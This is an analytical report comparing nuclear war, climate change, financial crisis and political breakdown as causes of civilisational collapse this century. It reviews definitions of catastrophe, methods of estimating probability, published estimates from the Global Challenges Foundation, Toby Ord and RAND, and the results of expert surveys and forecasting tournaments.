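# Nuclear war, climate change, financial crisis and political breakdown compared as causes of civilisational collapse this century

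## What is being compared, and what counts as collapse

Civilisational collapse is a drastic, lasting and worldwide fall in population and in political, economic and social complexity. States and empires have fallen many times, but a worldwide collapse has no precedent, and researchers disagree about what would be most likely to cause one. The dangers they discuss include nuclear war, climate change, financial crisis and political breakdown. People have compared climate change with nuclear war since at least 1988, when a conference in Toronto declared that the ultimate consequences of climate change could be "second only to a global nuclear war" (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, *Climate Endgame*, 2022). Researchers have made far fewer numerical estimates for financial crisis and political breakdown than for the other two.

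### Four dangers of different kinds

A nuclear war would start on a particular day, and the explosions might be over within hours. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) identify the aftermath as the most credible route to global catastrophe. Smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields would dim the sun for years, and the resulting cooling, called nuclear winter, would make harvests fail. States hold about 12,500 warheads, according to the review, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. Since a nuclear war either breaks out in a given year or does not, its likelihood can be expressed as an annual chance.

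Climate change is a trend, and it is already under way, so there is little point in asking how likely it is to occur. The open questions are how far it will go and how well societies will cope. In 2022 Kemp and colleagues put the world on course for 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100. Much of the harm comes later still. On current policy the sea will most likely rise 75 cm this century, writes Halstead (2023), in *Climate Change Longtermism*, but 10 metres over 10,000 years. Anyone who stops the clock at 2100 therefore leaves out more of the damage from climate change than of the damage from a war. (Nuclear winter is also a change of climate, strictly speaking. By convention "climate change" means the warming that human emissions cause.)

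A financial crisis is a failure that spreads through a network. A bank that cannot pay its debts weakens its creditors, who sell assets to raise cash. Those sales push prices down and weaken everyone else who holds the same assets. Kemp and colleagues give the crisis of 2007–2008 as an example of "synchronous failures" that spread across countries and systems together. Falling asset prices do not kill people directly, so a crash could lead to collapse only through its effects on trade, food supply or public budgets, or by leading to war. That may be why lists of catastrophic risks rarely include financial crisis separately and tend to place it within a broader category, such as "global system collapse".

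Political breakdown is a change in institutions. It includes state failure, civil war and, at the opposite extreme, a regime that nobody can ever remove. It can cause the other dangers, as when a government in turmoil loses control of its weapons, and any of them can cause it. Kemp and colleagues define societal collapse partly as "significant sociopolitical fragmentation and/or state failure", which makes political breakdown part of the outcome that researchers are trying to predict. Anyone estimating how likely it is to cause a collapse may therefore count one event as both cause and effect.

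### Collapse, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

The Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) defines collapse as a fall in both population and complexity. Kemp and colleagues require a rapid, enduring and significant loss of capital and of a system's identity, and treat large-scale death as something that can follow. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines collapse as the decline of a variable below a threshold at which a society can no longer perform basic functions such as providing food, housing and security. If most of the world's governments failed and nearly everybody survived, that could be a collapse under either of the last two definitions, but not under the Foundation's stricter one. The choice of definition matters a good deal for political breakdown and financial crisis, which can wreck institutions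 without killing a large share of the population.

A global catastrophe is an event whose worldwide harm exceeds a stated severity threshold. Published thresholds vary widely. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a web page from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that accompanies a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, excludes a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage and includes one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. It deliberately leaves cases between those levels undecided. Later writers, including Baum (2009) in a review of the book, have used the upper figures as the definition.

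Most of the other thresholds are far higher. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues) uses the death of about a tenth of the world's population, or a comparable impact. That is some 800 million people today. The US National Research Council used one billion deaths in 2010. The astronomer David Morrison, writing about asteroids in 1992, proposed a quarter of humanity, or about two billion people today. Kemp and colleagues also use 25%, but they require severe disruption to critical systems such as food supply as well, and they call the 10% level "global decimation". They concede that the cut-offs are partly arbitrary, though the world has lost 10% of its population before and never 25%.

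The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, which makes it a global catastrophe under the 2008 definition but not under any of the others. A deep worldwide depression might cost more than $10 trillion, a threshold equal to less than a tenth of one year's world output, but it would kill far less than 10% of the population. Financial crisis therefore has a strong claim to be a global catastrophe under the 2008 definition and a weak claim under the others, regardless of how likely such a crisis is.

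Some definitions don't include a number. Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh's 2014 definition is a large and damaging change to the state of the global human system. Shahar Avin and colleagues' 2018 definition is a significant reduction in humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These definitions are closer to what worries people about collapse, but they are harder to apply.

Existential catastrophe is the most severe outcome on the scale. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applies the term to the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and to the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. A collapse qualifies if civilisation never recovers, or if it rebuilds and falls again in an endless cycle, but not if it recovers after a few centuries. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential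 Risks* (2002), classed a conventional world war and a decade-long Nazi-style empire as "endurable", horrible as both would be, because humanity could eventually recover from them.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives three examples in which humanity survives. In the first, an all-out nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never re-emerges. In the second, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the whole world. In the third, extreme climate change permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support. These examples cover three of the four dangers compared in this report, but not financial crisis.

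A definition that requires permanence is hard to apply because nobody can observe permanence. Greaves points out that someone living just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last. Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, objects that, taken literally, this excludes any event that left even an infinitesimal chance of fulfilling that potential. Kemp and colleagues call the usual definition "deeply ambiguous" because it requires agreement on what the human future ought to contain. Kemp (2023) goes further and holds that "Is climate change an existential threat?" is not a sensible question. These are good reasons to prefer a death toll for scientific work, although a death toll does not distinguish a temporary collapse from a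 permanent one.

### Probability and severity

Risk is usually defined as probability times severity. A 50% chance of a million deaths and a 0.05% chance of a billion deaths both come to 500,000 expected deaths. Few people would regard them as the same problem, and their order in a ranking would depend on whether it was by likelihood or severity. Many published risk rankings compare only the probability of events above some threshold of severity. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) warn in their survey, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, that this is enough only if all the events compared are equally severe, as they would be if they all meant extinction.

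In Baum's definition, an event of severity *S* poses a global catastrophic risk if there is any chance that *S* exceeds a threshold, *S*ₜ, and a nontrivial risk if that chance exceeds a minimum that the analyst picks. Poorly understood dangers therefore tend to qualify. If two dangers have the same average severity, somewhat below the threshold, the one whose severity researchers know less precisely will usually be more likely to exceed it. Baum admits that the extra uncertainty may all lie at the mild end, but concludes that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to leave a danger out. That seems right for deciding what to study. It works less well for ranking, since a danger can rank higher simply through neglect, and researchers have badly neglected political breakdown.

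"Probability" can mean two things, as Beard and colleagues explain. In the frequentist sense, it is how often something happens, which we learn by counting past cases. In the Bayesian sense, it is a degree of belief. A person starts with a prior judgement, revises it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives, and should give others the reasons for it. Wars, coups and banking crises have happened often enough to count, but global collapse has never happened. An estimate of the chance that any of the four dangers ends in collapse is therefore at least partly a degree of belief, even if it begins with a careful count.

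Bostrom defends using such beliefs with the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether there is a hungry lion inside. He also points out that a calculation may itself be wrong. Suppose a model puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the model has a serious flaw. If the disaster would have a 1% chance in the flawed case, the possible flaw adds ten in a million to the risk, which is nearly all of the total.

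### From one year to a hundred

Historical records usually yield an annual rate, while the question concerns a century. The conversion is short. If the chance of an event in any one year is *p*, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through 100 such years is (1 − *p*)^100. The chance that the event happens at least once is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^100

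A constant annual risk of 1% compounds to about 63% over a century, rather than the 100% given by multiplying 1% by 100. An annual risk of 0.1% compounds to about 9.5%, and a 10% risk over a century corresponds to roughly 0.105% a year.

The 9.5% comes from compounding a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction over a century. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cited the 0.1% from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, which had used it as a discount rate in its model. The figure led to the claim that a person was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. *The end is nigh!* (Cook, 2016) reported that within days a mathematician had criticised the calculations and the team had to add context. The compounding was correct, but the input was weak because the 0.1% was a modelling assumption, not a measurement of how often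 species like ours die out.

The formula also assumes that *p* is the same every year and that each year is independent of the last, which is a strong assumption for all four dangers. The chance of nuclear war changes with arsenals, leaders and international crises. Warming accumulates, so its dangers in 2090 will differ from those in 2030. Financial crises and revolutions can also change the risk in later years, because governments rewrite the rules for banks after a crisis, and a revolution may remove the regime that was at risk.

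Uncertainty about the rate also affects the result, even if the true rate is constant. Suppose an analyst thinks the rate is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year. The chance over a century is then either zero or about 87%, which averages to about 43%. Putting the average rate of 1% into the formula gives 63%, which is too high.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented and don't describe any real danger. Danger A has a 10% chance of occurring this century. If it occurs, half the cases kill a tenth of humanity, and one in 1,000 ends in collapse without recovery. Danger B has a 90% chance of occurring, but only 2% of cases kill a tenth of humanity, and one in 2,000 ends in collapse without recovery.

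| Invented danger | Chance of occurring | Chance that it kills a tenth of humanity | Chance of collapse without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% × 50% = 5% | 10% × 0.1% = 0.01% |
| B | 90% | 90% × 2% = 1.8% | 90% × 0.05% = 0.045% |

A is nearly three times as likely as B to cause mass death, but B is four and a half times as likely to cause a collapse that never ends. Two researchers could therefore agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about which danger is greater. Once it has happened, A is more likely than B to lead to either outcome. B is the more likely cause of a collapse that never ends only because B itself is so much more likely to happen.

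One could try to rank A and B by adding the two outcomes together, with a weight for how much worse an unrecovered collapse is than the death of a tenth of humanity. A ranks first if the weight is below about 91, and B if it is above. If only people now alive count, the weight cannot be much above 10, because killing everyone causes only ten times as many deaths as killing a tenth, so A ranks first. But Bostrom estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives. If an unrecovered collapse prevents most of those, the weight runs into the millions and B ranks first by a wide margin.

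Bostrom cites the philosopher Derek Parfit in support. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the opposite, because only the second war destroys humanity's whole future. Greaves notes that this depends on contested ethics. On some views, which focus mainly on how particular people are affected, it is much less clear how bad the absence of future generations would be.

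Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and found no single best method for making such estimates. Some researchers publish their own judgement or poll experts and forecasters. Others count past wars and crises, simulate harvests, or estimate the value of lost output. Still others study how one failure causes the next and whether survivors could rebuild, and the numbers in the last column of the table would have to come from this kind of study.

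## Published estimates and how their authors reached them

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, which Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong wrote for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2015, covers all four dangers. Nuclear war and extreme climate change each have their own entry. Financial crisis falls under "global system collapse", meaning a worldwide economic or societal collapse. Political breakdown falls partly under that entry and partly under "future bad global governance". Pamlin and Armstrong give probabilities for nuclear war and climate change but not for the other two entries.

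### A list from the literature and two workshops

For the literature review, a team led by Seth Baum gathered 178 relevant books and reports and identified 40 publications that survey several worldwide dangers at once. They went through the 22 they could obtain, along with ten reports from the World Economic Forum, which they counted as one. Climate change came up in 21 of these surveys, nuclear war in 18, government failure in 8 and system failure in 7. The team then kept only dangers that some publication indicated could have an "infinite" impact and that people could make less likely or less harmful.

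In January 2014 the project held two workshops, one in Oxford with risk researchers and one in London with people from the financial sector. The participants removed nothing from the list and added global system collapse. Pamlin and Armstrong concede that little research existed to verify how bad such a collapse could be, and that nobody had worked out which parts of the economic and political system would have to fail. They left out "fiscal crises" and "unemployment", which some of the literature mentions, because they considered them "obviously of another magnitude". The list therefore excludes an ordinary financial crisis but includes the worldwide failure that one might set off. This is defensible, but nobody on the project estimated how often a financial crisis leads to global system collapse, which a ranking would need.

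Each danger was to be given two probabilities, one for an "infinite impact" and one for reaching the "infinite threshold". An infinite impact means that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers. The infinite threshold is a lower level of harm that could start a chain of events leading to collapse and later to an infinite impact. Experts suggested the fairly quick death of two billion people as a tentative marker for the threshold.

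The authors do not apply that marker consistently. They exclude tsunamis for falling short of "2 billion negatively affected", and their entry on ecological catastrophe refers to two billion people suffering. The report also mentions that about two billion people already live in poverty. A deep worldwide depression could plausibly pass the threshold if it counts people harmed, but would come nowhere near it if it counts only deaths.

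The Global Challenges Foundation's "best current estimate" for nuclear war is a 5% chance of passing the threshold in the next 100 years and a 0.005% chance of an infinite impact, one that ends civilisation for good. For extreme climate change the figures are 5% and 0.01%, but over 200 years, because emissions take so long to have their effects. Spread evenly, the climate figures come to about 2.5% and 0.005% per century, so the chance of passing the threshold is half that for nuclear war and the chance of an infinite impact is the same. Since warming accumulates, the first of the two centuries probably carries less than half of the climate risk. Nuclear war is therefore the greater risk this century by the report's figures.

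Dividing one column by the other gives the chance that a catastrophe at the threshold goes on to become an infinite impact. It is 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 500 for climate change and 1 in 50,000 for a pandemic. The authors say the pandemic figure is low because disease leaves infrastructure and ecosystems intact, so survivors would be in a better position. They do not explain the difference between nuclear war and climate change, and a factor of two is too small to mean much in numbers this rough.

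It is hard to tell where the numbers came from. The endnote on nuclear war lists a 1989 article on its probability, a risk analysis of deterrence by the engineer Martin Hellman, a 2005 survey on weapons proliferation, simulations of nuclear winter and an interview about whether nuclear winter could cause extinction. Pamlin, who wrote the probability chapter, does not show how these sources lead to 5% or 0.005%. The endnote for the supervolcano estimate begins "Sources for the estimations include" but names none. The authors do call their figures "placeholder estimates" and say they published them to provoke better ones.

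### Why two dangers have no number

Pamlin rated each danger on how well researchers understand the steps from today to an infinite impact, how much data they have, and what kind of probability estimates already exist. Pamlin rated the steps to global system collapse as poorly understood because the world economy has a very large number of parts that react to one another. It has been this interconnected for only a few years, since it depends on infrastructure that did not exist before the internet, and it keeps changing as it gains connections and speed. Pamlin adds that nearly all research on the subject deals with economic or geopolitical consequences, and hardly any with complete collapse or human suffering. The project found no published estimate that such a collapse would pass the threshold, so it entered "not available" in both columns for estimates.

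The entry on bad global governance also reads "not available" twice, with less explanation. Pamlin calls this risk totally different from the others and says elsewhere in the chapter that very little relevant data exists. Pamlin thinks it would take something extraordinary for a failed system of government to arise on a world scale, because nations defend their sovereignty almost regardless of the consequences. Measurement is also difficult because, as Pamlin and Armstrong observe, comparing enduring poverty, deaths and repression is a question of values that counting lives cannot settle.

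These obstacles are real, but they don't fully account for the gaps. The list also includes "unknown consequences", meaning dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Nobody can describe the steps that lead to them, and there is no data on them, yet the report gives them a 5% chance of passing the threshold and a 0.1% chance of an infinite impact. The only source in the endnote is a 2008 Oxford survey. Pamlin was collecting existing estimates, and somebody had asked experts about unknown dangers but apparently not about a collapse of the world economy. A missing number in the report is therefore no evidence that a danger is small, or even that it is harder to estimate than the others.

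### One in a thousand

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives personal estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. He puts it at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. For delayed effects, such as those of warming, the estimate is the chance of passing the point of no return within the century.

Ord asks readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective, and says they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. Any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. Nuclear war could thus be at 1 in 3,000 and climate change at 1 in 333, or the reverse, a ninefold difference in either direction. Ord places the two dangers in the same broad band but does not claim that they are equal.

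Ord assesses nuclear war and climate change by first asking whether anyone would survive. New Zealand and parts of Australia might survive a nuclear winter, perhaps with their technology and institutions intact. Baum quotes Ord as "inclined to believe that the central nuclear winter scenario is not an existential catastrophe". For climate change, Ord considers warming of 20 °C, far beyond ordinary projections. Even then, some coasts and high ground would stay cool enough for people to live there, and Ord finds it "hard to see how any realistic level of heat stress" could end humanity's prospects.

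If the expected version of each disaster leaves survivors who can rebuild, the 1 in 1,000 estimate must mostly reflect the chance that things turn out much worse than expected. Allowing for that is reasonable, but no calculation connects the argument to the figure. A reader who accepted every step could still estimate 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

Ord's estimate of 0.1% for nuclear war is 20 times the Foundation's 0.005%, and their per-century estimates for climate change differ by the same factor. The outcomes they estimate are similar enough that differences in definition are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

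Ord's table has no row for financial crisis or political breakdown. Its row for "other anthropogenic risks", at about 1 in 50, presumably includes a lasting dystopia, since the book discusses that possibility but gives it no row of its own. If even a tenth of that 1 in 50 comes from political dangers, they rank above nuclear war and climate change.

In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said the outlook on climate change had improved because expected emissions had fallen and scientists had narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds to them. He said the outlook on nuclear war had worsened with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. On this account, nuclear war now ranks above climate change as a risk, though both could still be within the range his original estimates allowed.

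Other authors have assessed climate change in words, and Baum collects several of their assessments. Frame and Allen (2008) described it as "tough, but endurable". Mark Lynas (2020) considered a full collapse of human societies probable at 4 °C of warming, but thought extinction unlikely even at 5 °C. Wagner and Weitzman (2015) called anything above 6 °C an indisputable global catastrophe. Lynas sounds far more alarmed than Ord, but both could be right, because Lynas is writing about collapse and Ord about a loss from which humanity never recovers.

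### Does Ord's definition treat uncertainty as safety?

Baum thinks Ord's low figures are partly due to the definition behind them, which taken literally rules out any event that leaves even a slim hope. On this reading, any uncertainty about how bad an event would be is a reason to call it safe. Baum's example is the 20 °C world. People might survive on cool coasts and high ground, but the soil there might be poor, the terrain too steep or the rain unreliable, and people might fail to use a refuge that does exist.

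As a point about definitions, this confuses uncertainty beforehand about which outcome will follow with whatever slim hope of recovery remains afterwards. Someone who plays Russian roulette will probably live, but the game is still dangerous under a strict definition of death, because the chance of dying is part of the probability and not the definition. Ord's table likewise gives nuclear war 1 in 1,000, even though Ord expects people to survive the central scenario. Baum is right about the slim hope, but a definition based on expected value, which Greaves uses to describe the loss from extinction, would avoid the problem, because one chance in a billion of recovery is worth almost nothing.

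Baum also treats "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" as interchangeable in this argument, which explains much of the disagreement with Ord. The death of a quarter of humanity is far more likely than the permanent loss of its future, so someone estimating the first should get a higher number whatever they think about uncertainty. Baum's objection has more force against Ord's reasoning than against his estimate. Ord argues that some people could survive somewhere, but this is weak evidence that they would, and Baum points out that the technology Ord expects New Zealand to keep depends on global supply chains.

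Baum argues that a wider spread of possible outcomes makes a danger more likely to pass a severity threshold. Baum measures the spread as the distance between the upper and lower limits of severity where these exist, and as the standard deviation where they don't. The argument works in this invented example, where the threshold is the death of 25% of humanity. Danger C would certainly kill 10%. Danger D has a 20% chance of killing 50% and an 80% chance of killing nobody. Both would kill 10% on average, but only D could pass the threshold.

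If both averages rise to 30%, C certainly kills 30% and always exceeds the threshold, while D has an even chance of killing 10% or 50% and exceeds it only half the time. When the average is above the threshold, then, uncertainty makes exceeding it less likely. For the four dangers, the average outcome is almost certainly below a threshold as high as collapse, so Baum's version applies.

If researchers' probabilities are honest, they have no reason to expect that learning more will lower the extra risk on average. Perfect research on the original D would have a 20% chance of showing that it kills half of humanity and an 80% chance of showing that it kills nobody. The probability of that death toll would rise to 100% in the first case and fall to 0% in the second, so its expected value after the research is still 20%.

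The argument cannot establish how large a danger is. Baum writes that two dangers may have an equal claim to a place on the list and still differ greatly in magnitude. Under this argument, financial crisis and political breakdown belong on the list, since nobody has shown that their worst cases stay below the threshold.

### An official list of six

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. RAND, a research organisation that runs a study centre for the Department of Homeland Security, produced the assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet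 impacts, and artificial intelligence.

The officials who commissioned the work asked for those six, following the Act's concern with a set of named threats and hazards. Their request did not include finance or politics, so the absence of these two does not mean that Willis and colleagues examined them and found them harmless. The Act's definition of a global catastrophic risk might have covered them. As quoted by Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*, it involves events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale. The definition sets no minimum death toll, and a long worldwide depression could arguably meet it.

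Willis and colleagues conclude that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and that ecological damage could even lead to extinction. The economic loss could reach hundreds of trillions of dollars. They report estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%, without choosing between them. The level of risk depends on human decisions and can change quickly. They consider the direct effects of the weapons well understood and the indirect effects less predictable, though better studied than those of many other catastrophes.

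Their assessment of climate change is milder. They think a rise of 2 °C is likely and would be catastrophic locally and regionally, but not globally. They put the chance of a rise of more than 4 °C at under 1%, but think it could be catastrophic. Temperature forecasts are robust for the near term and less certain for later decades. They expect the risk from both nuclear war and climate change to grow over the next decade.

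The "more than 80%" figure is the top of a range for the chance that a nuclear war breaks out, and "under 1%" is the chance of reaching a given level of warming. Since neither measures the chance of collapse, comparing them does not show that nuclear war is far more likely to cause it. The 1% would be a ceiling on the chance of climate catastrophe only if less warming could not cause one, and Baum argues that it could, through a longer chain of events. Willis and colleagues titled one part of their report "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities", and their summary is more useful for judging how bad things could get and how good the evidence is than for estimating probabilities.

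Willis and colleagues think the factors that will raise or lower these risks include the maturity of global governance and failures of human development that threaten the stability of societies. They treat political trouble as a cause of the listed dangers, but do not list it separately or give it its own estimate.

| Source | What the figure measures | Nuclear war | Climate change | Financial crisis and political breakdown |
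|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Challenges Foundation | Passing the "infinite threshold" | 5% in 100 years | 5% in 200 years | Listed under broader headings, no figure |
| Global Challenges Foundation | "Infinite impact" | 0.005% in 100 years | 0.01% in 200 years | Listed under broader headings, no figure |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | About 0.1% in 100 years | About 0.1% in 100 years | No separate rows |
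| Willis and colleagues | War breaking out; warming above 4 °C | Negligible to over 80% this century | Under 1% | Outside the request |

### Ten ways to make an estimate

Beard and colleagues judged the methods used to produce such estimates by four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the little evidence there is. Uncertainty covers whether it shows how unsure the estimator is and helps to correct for bias. Accessibility is whether a small research group could use it, and utility is whether its results are credible and help people make decisions. They scored each method from very low to high and described their assessment as informal.

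| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation from past events and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (linked conditional probabilities) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
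| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaging experts' opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Averaging with more weight for better forecasters | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

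The methods that anyone can use are mostly weak. Of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Ord's table appeared too late for the review, but it is one person's judgement, though a well-informed one. The *12 Risks* report is harder to classify. Beard and colleagues group its literature review and workshops with structured discussion among experts, which scores well, but they also criticise the report's "lack of a transparent methodology for establishing probabilities". The workshops determined which dangers were listed, so the good score applies more to the choice of dangers than to their probabilities.

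Their most serious complaint is that researchers keep repeating badly made estimates when better ones exist. Their example is a figure for supervolcanic eruptions that existential risk researchers often cite and volcanologists tend to consider too pessimistic. Several authors cite a 2006 working paper for a probability of extinction, although it was never published and no copy is available online. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the danger of a pandemic starting from influenza research, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Hellman, whose analysis of deterrence is among the Foundation's sources on nuclear war, openly selected evidence to avoid seeming "alarmist".

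Beard and colleagues attribute much of this to reputation. An estimator who admits uncertainty looks less credible, and one who explains the reasoning gives critics something to fault. They also suspect that people accept one famous person's verdict more readily than a group's combined verdict. This doesn't make the resulting numbers wrong, but how often a number is cited is a poor guide to its quality.

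Baum answered the review in 2020, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. One of Baum's points is that the probability of a catastrophe at a given level of severity is the product of two others:

*P* = *P*₁ × *P*₂

Here *P*₁ is the chance that the initial event happens, and *P*₂ is the chance that it then becomes severe enough to reach the threshold. The two need different kinds of research, which for a nuclear war means studying states and weapons to estimate *P*₁ and how well survivors cope to estimate *P*₂.

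Ord's table gives nuclear war and climate change the same 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, but the formula breaks the two figures down differently. Some estimates in the *12 Risks* report put the chance of nuclear conflict over the next century or so at around 10%. If that is right, Ord's figure implies a *P*₂ of 1%, meaning that one such conflict in 100 would be an existential catastrophe. Climate change is already happening, so *P*₁ is 1 and *P*₂ is 0.1%, or one in 1,000. Financial crises happen so often that their *P*₁ over a century is also close to 1, but none of the three comparisons includes an estimate of their *P*₂.

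Baum also argued that better results generally take more effort, and that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that rigour and accessibility trade off, but replied that the field could easily improve on both. Their original review supports this claim. A few hours of training with free tools teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, and few people who publish these estimates have reported taking any.

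### Estimators who know one another

Several of the published estimates are not very independent of one another, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The *12 Risks* report, published five years before Ord's *The Precipice*, names Ord and Hellman among its contributors. Baum, who led the report's literature review, later objected to Ord's definition. He also built on the review by Beard and colleagues, who thank Ord for suggestions. Four of the report's twelve entries, including the one on unknown dangers, draw on the 2008 Oxford survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who both helped with the report.

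The cost of this is easy to work out. Suppose that *n* people each make an estimate with an error of variance σ², and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If ten estimators are independent, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is zero, and averaging their estimates cuts the variance to a tenth of a single estimate's. If ρ is 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, averaging ten estimates cuts the variance to 55%, slightly worse than averaging two independent ones, and adding a thousand more would barely help. Nobody has measured ρ for estimates of collapse. Efforts to poll many people at once, such as the 2008 survey and the later Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, have the same problem to the extent that the participants had read the same few books.

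## Surveys of experts and forecasting tournaments

Some surveys ask for probabilities, such as the chance that nuclear weapons will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Others ask people to rate or rank their concern about a list of dangers. The probability surveys define their outcomes precisely, but they include little about climate change and nothing about financial crisis or political breakdown. The concern surveys cover all four dangers, but they also count harm far short of collapse.

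### An informal poll in Oxford

People attending a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008 answered an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median answers but not the number of respondents. For nuclear war, the medians were a 30% chance of at least a million deaths, a 10% chance of at least a billion, and a 1% chance of human extinction. For all wars together, including civil wars, they were 98%, 30% and 4%.

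Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating their results with caution. They left out blank answers, but some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero, in which case the medians are too high. Respondents had also chosen to attend a four-day conference on global catastrophe, so they were probably more worried than most academics.

The questionnaire had no row for climate change, financial crisis or political breakdown. Respondents could add other dangers, and several wrote in climate-induced disasters or a totalitarian world government, but without probabilities that could go in the table. The median estimate for the overall chance of extinction was 19%, and the medians for the listed causes add up to about 17% if nuclear war counts as part of all wars. That leaves about two percentage points for climate change, politics, asteroids and everything else. This is only a rough indication, because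 medians need not add up and some of the rows overlap.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people for accuracy, which is difficult when the subject is the end of civilisation. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, pointed out that feedback on accuracy is slow in this field and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Forecasters cannot be rewarded this decade for accurate predictions about 2100, and they could never be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

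From June to October 2022, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams, where they could compare and revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each included both superforecasters and experts. Finally, members of each merged team could read another team's summary of its arguments and revise their forecasts again.

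The organisers offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. They could check these predictions at once, without the long wait for real outcomes. In earlier experiments, forecasts made under this kind of scoring could be as accurate as forecasts scored against real outcomes. But it rewards knowing what the group thinks, even if the group is wrong.

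The tournament defined a nuclear catastrophe as incidents involving nuclear weapons killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. It defined nuclear extinction to include any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors. These are the median probabilities from the final stage, with a separate survey of college graduates for comparison.

| Group | Number of people | Nuclear catastrophe by 2050 | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Nuclear extinction by 2100 |
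|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 1.83% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts | 13 | 3.4% | 8% | 0.55% |
| General experts on existential risk | 14–15 | 3.08% | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| Experts on other subjects | 44–45 | 4% | 8% | 0.19% |
| College graduates | 478 | 6% | 10% | 2% |

The experts' 8% is the median of only 13 answers. It is close to the other experts' answers and to the 10% that the Oxford respondents gave for a billion deaths, but many of these people had read the same literature, so their answers are not fully independent.

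Civilisational collapse lies somewhere between the two outcomes. Civilisation could survive a war that killed a tenth of humanity, and its collapse could still leave hundreds of millions of people alive. The tournament therefore did not estimate the probability of collapse from nuclear war, but if its forecasters were right, the figure probably falls between those in the last two columns.

Superforecasters and nuclear experts differed by a factor of two on catastrophe and by more than seven on extinction. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough chance that a nuclear catastrophe would lead to extinction, which is about 1 in 54 for the superforecasters and 1 in 15 for the nuclear experts. The Oxford medians imply 1 in 10 for a war that kills a billion people. The *12 Risks* figures imply only 1 in 1,000, even though their "infinite impact" includes permanent collapse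 as well as extinction. People who roughly agree about the chance of a terrible nuclear war can therefore disagree a hundredfold about what would follow. The institute suspects that much of this disagreement is about nuclear winter.

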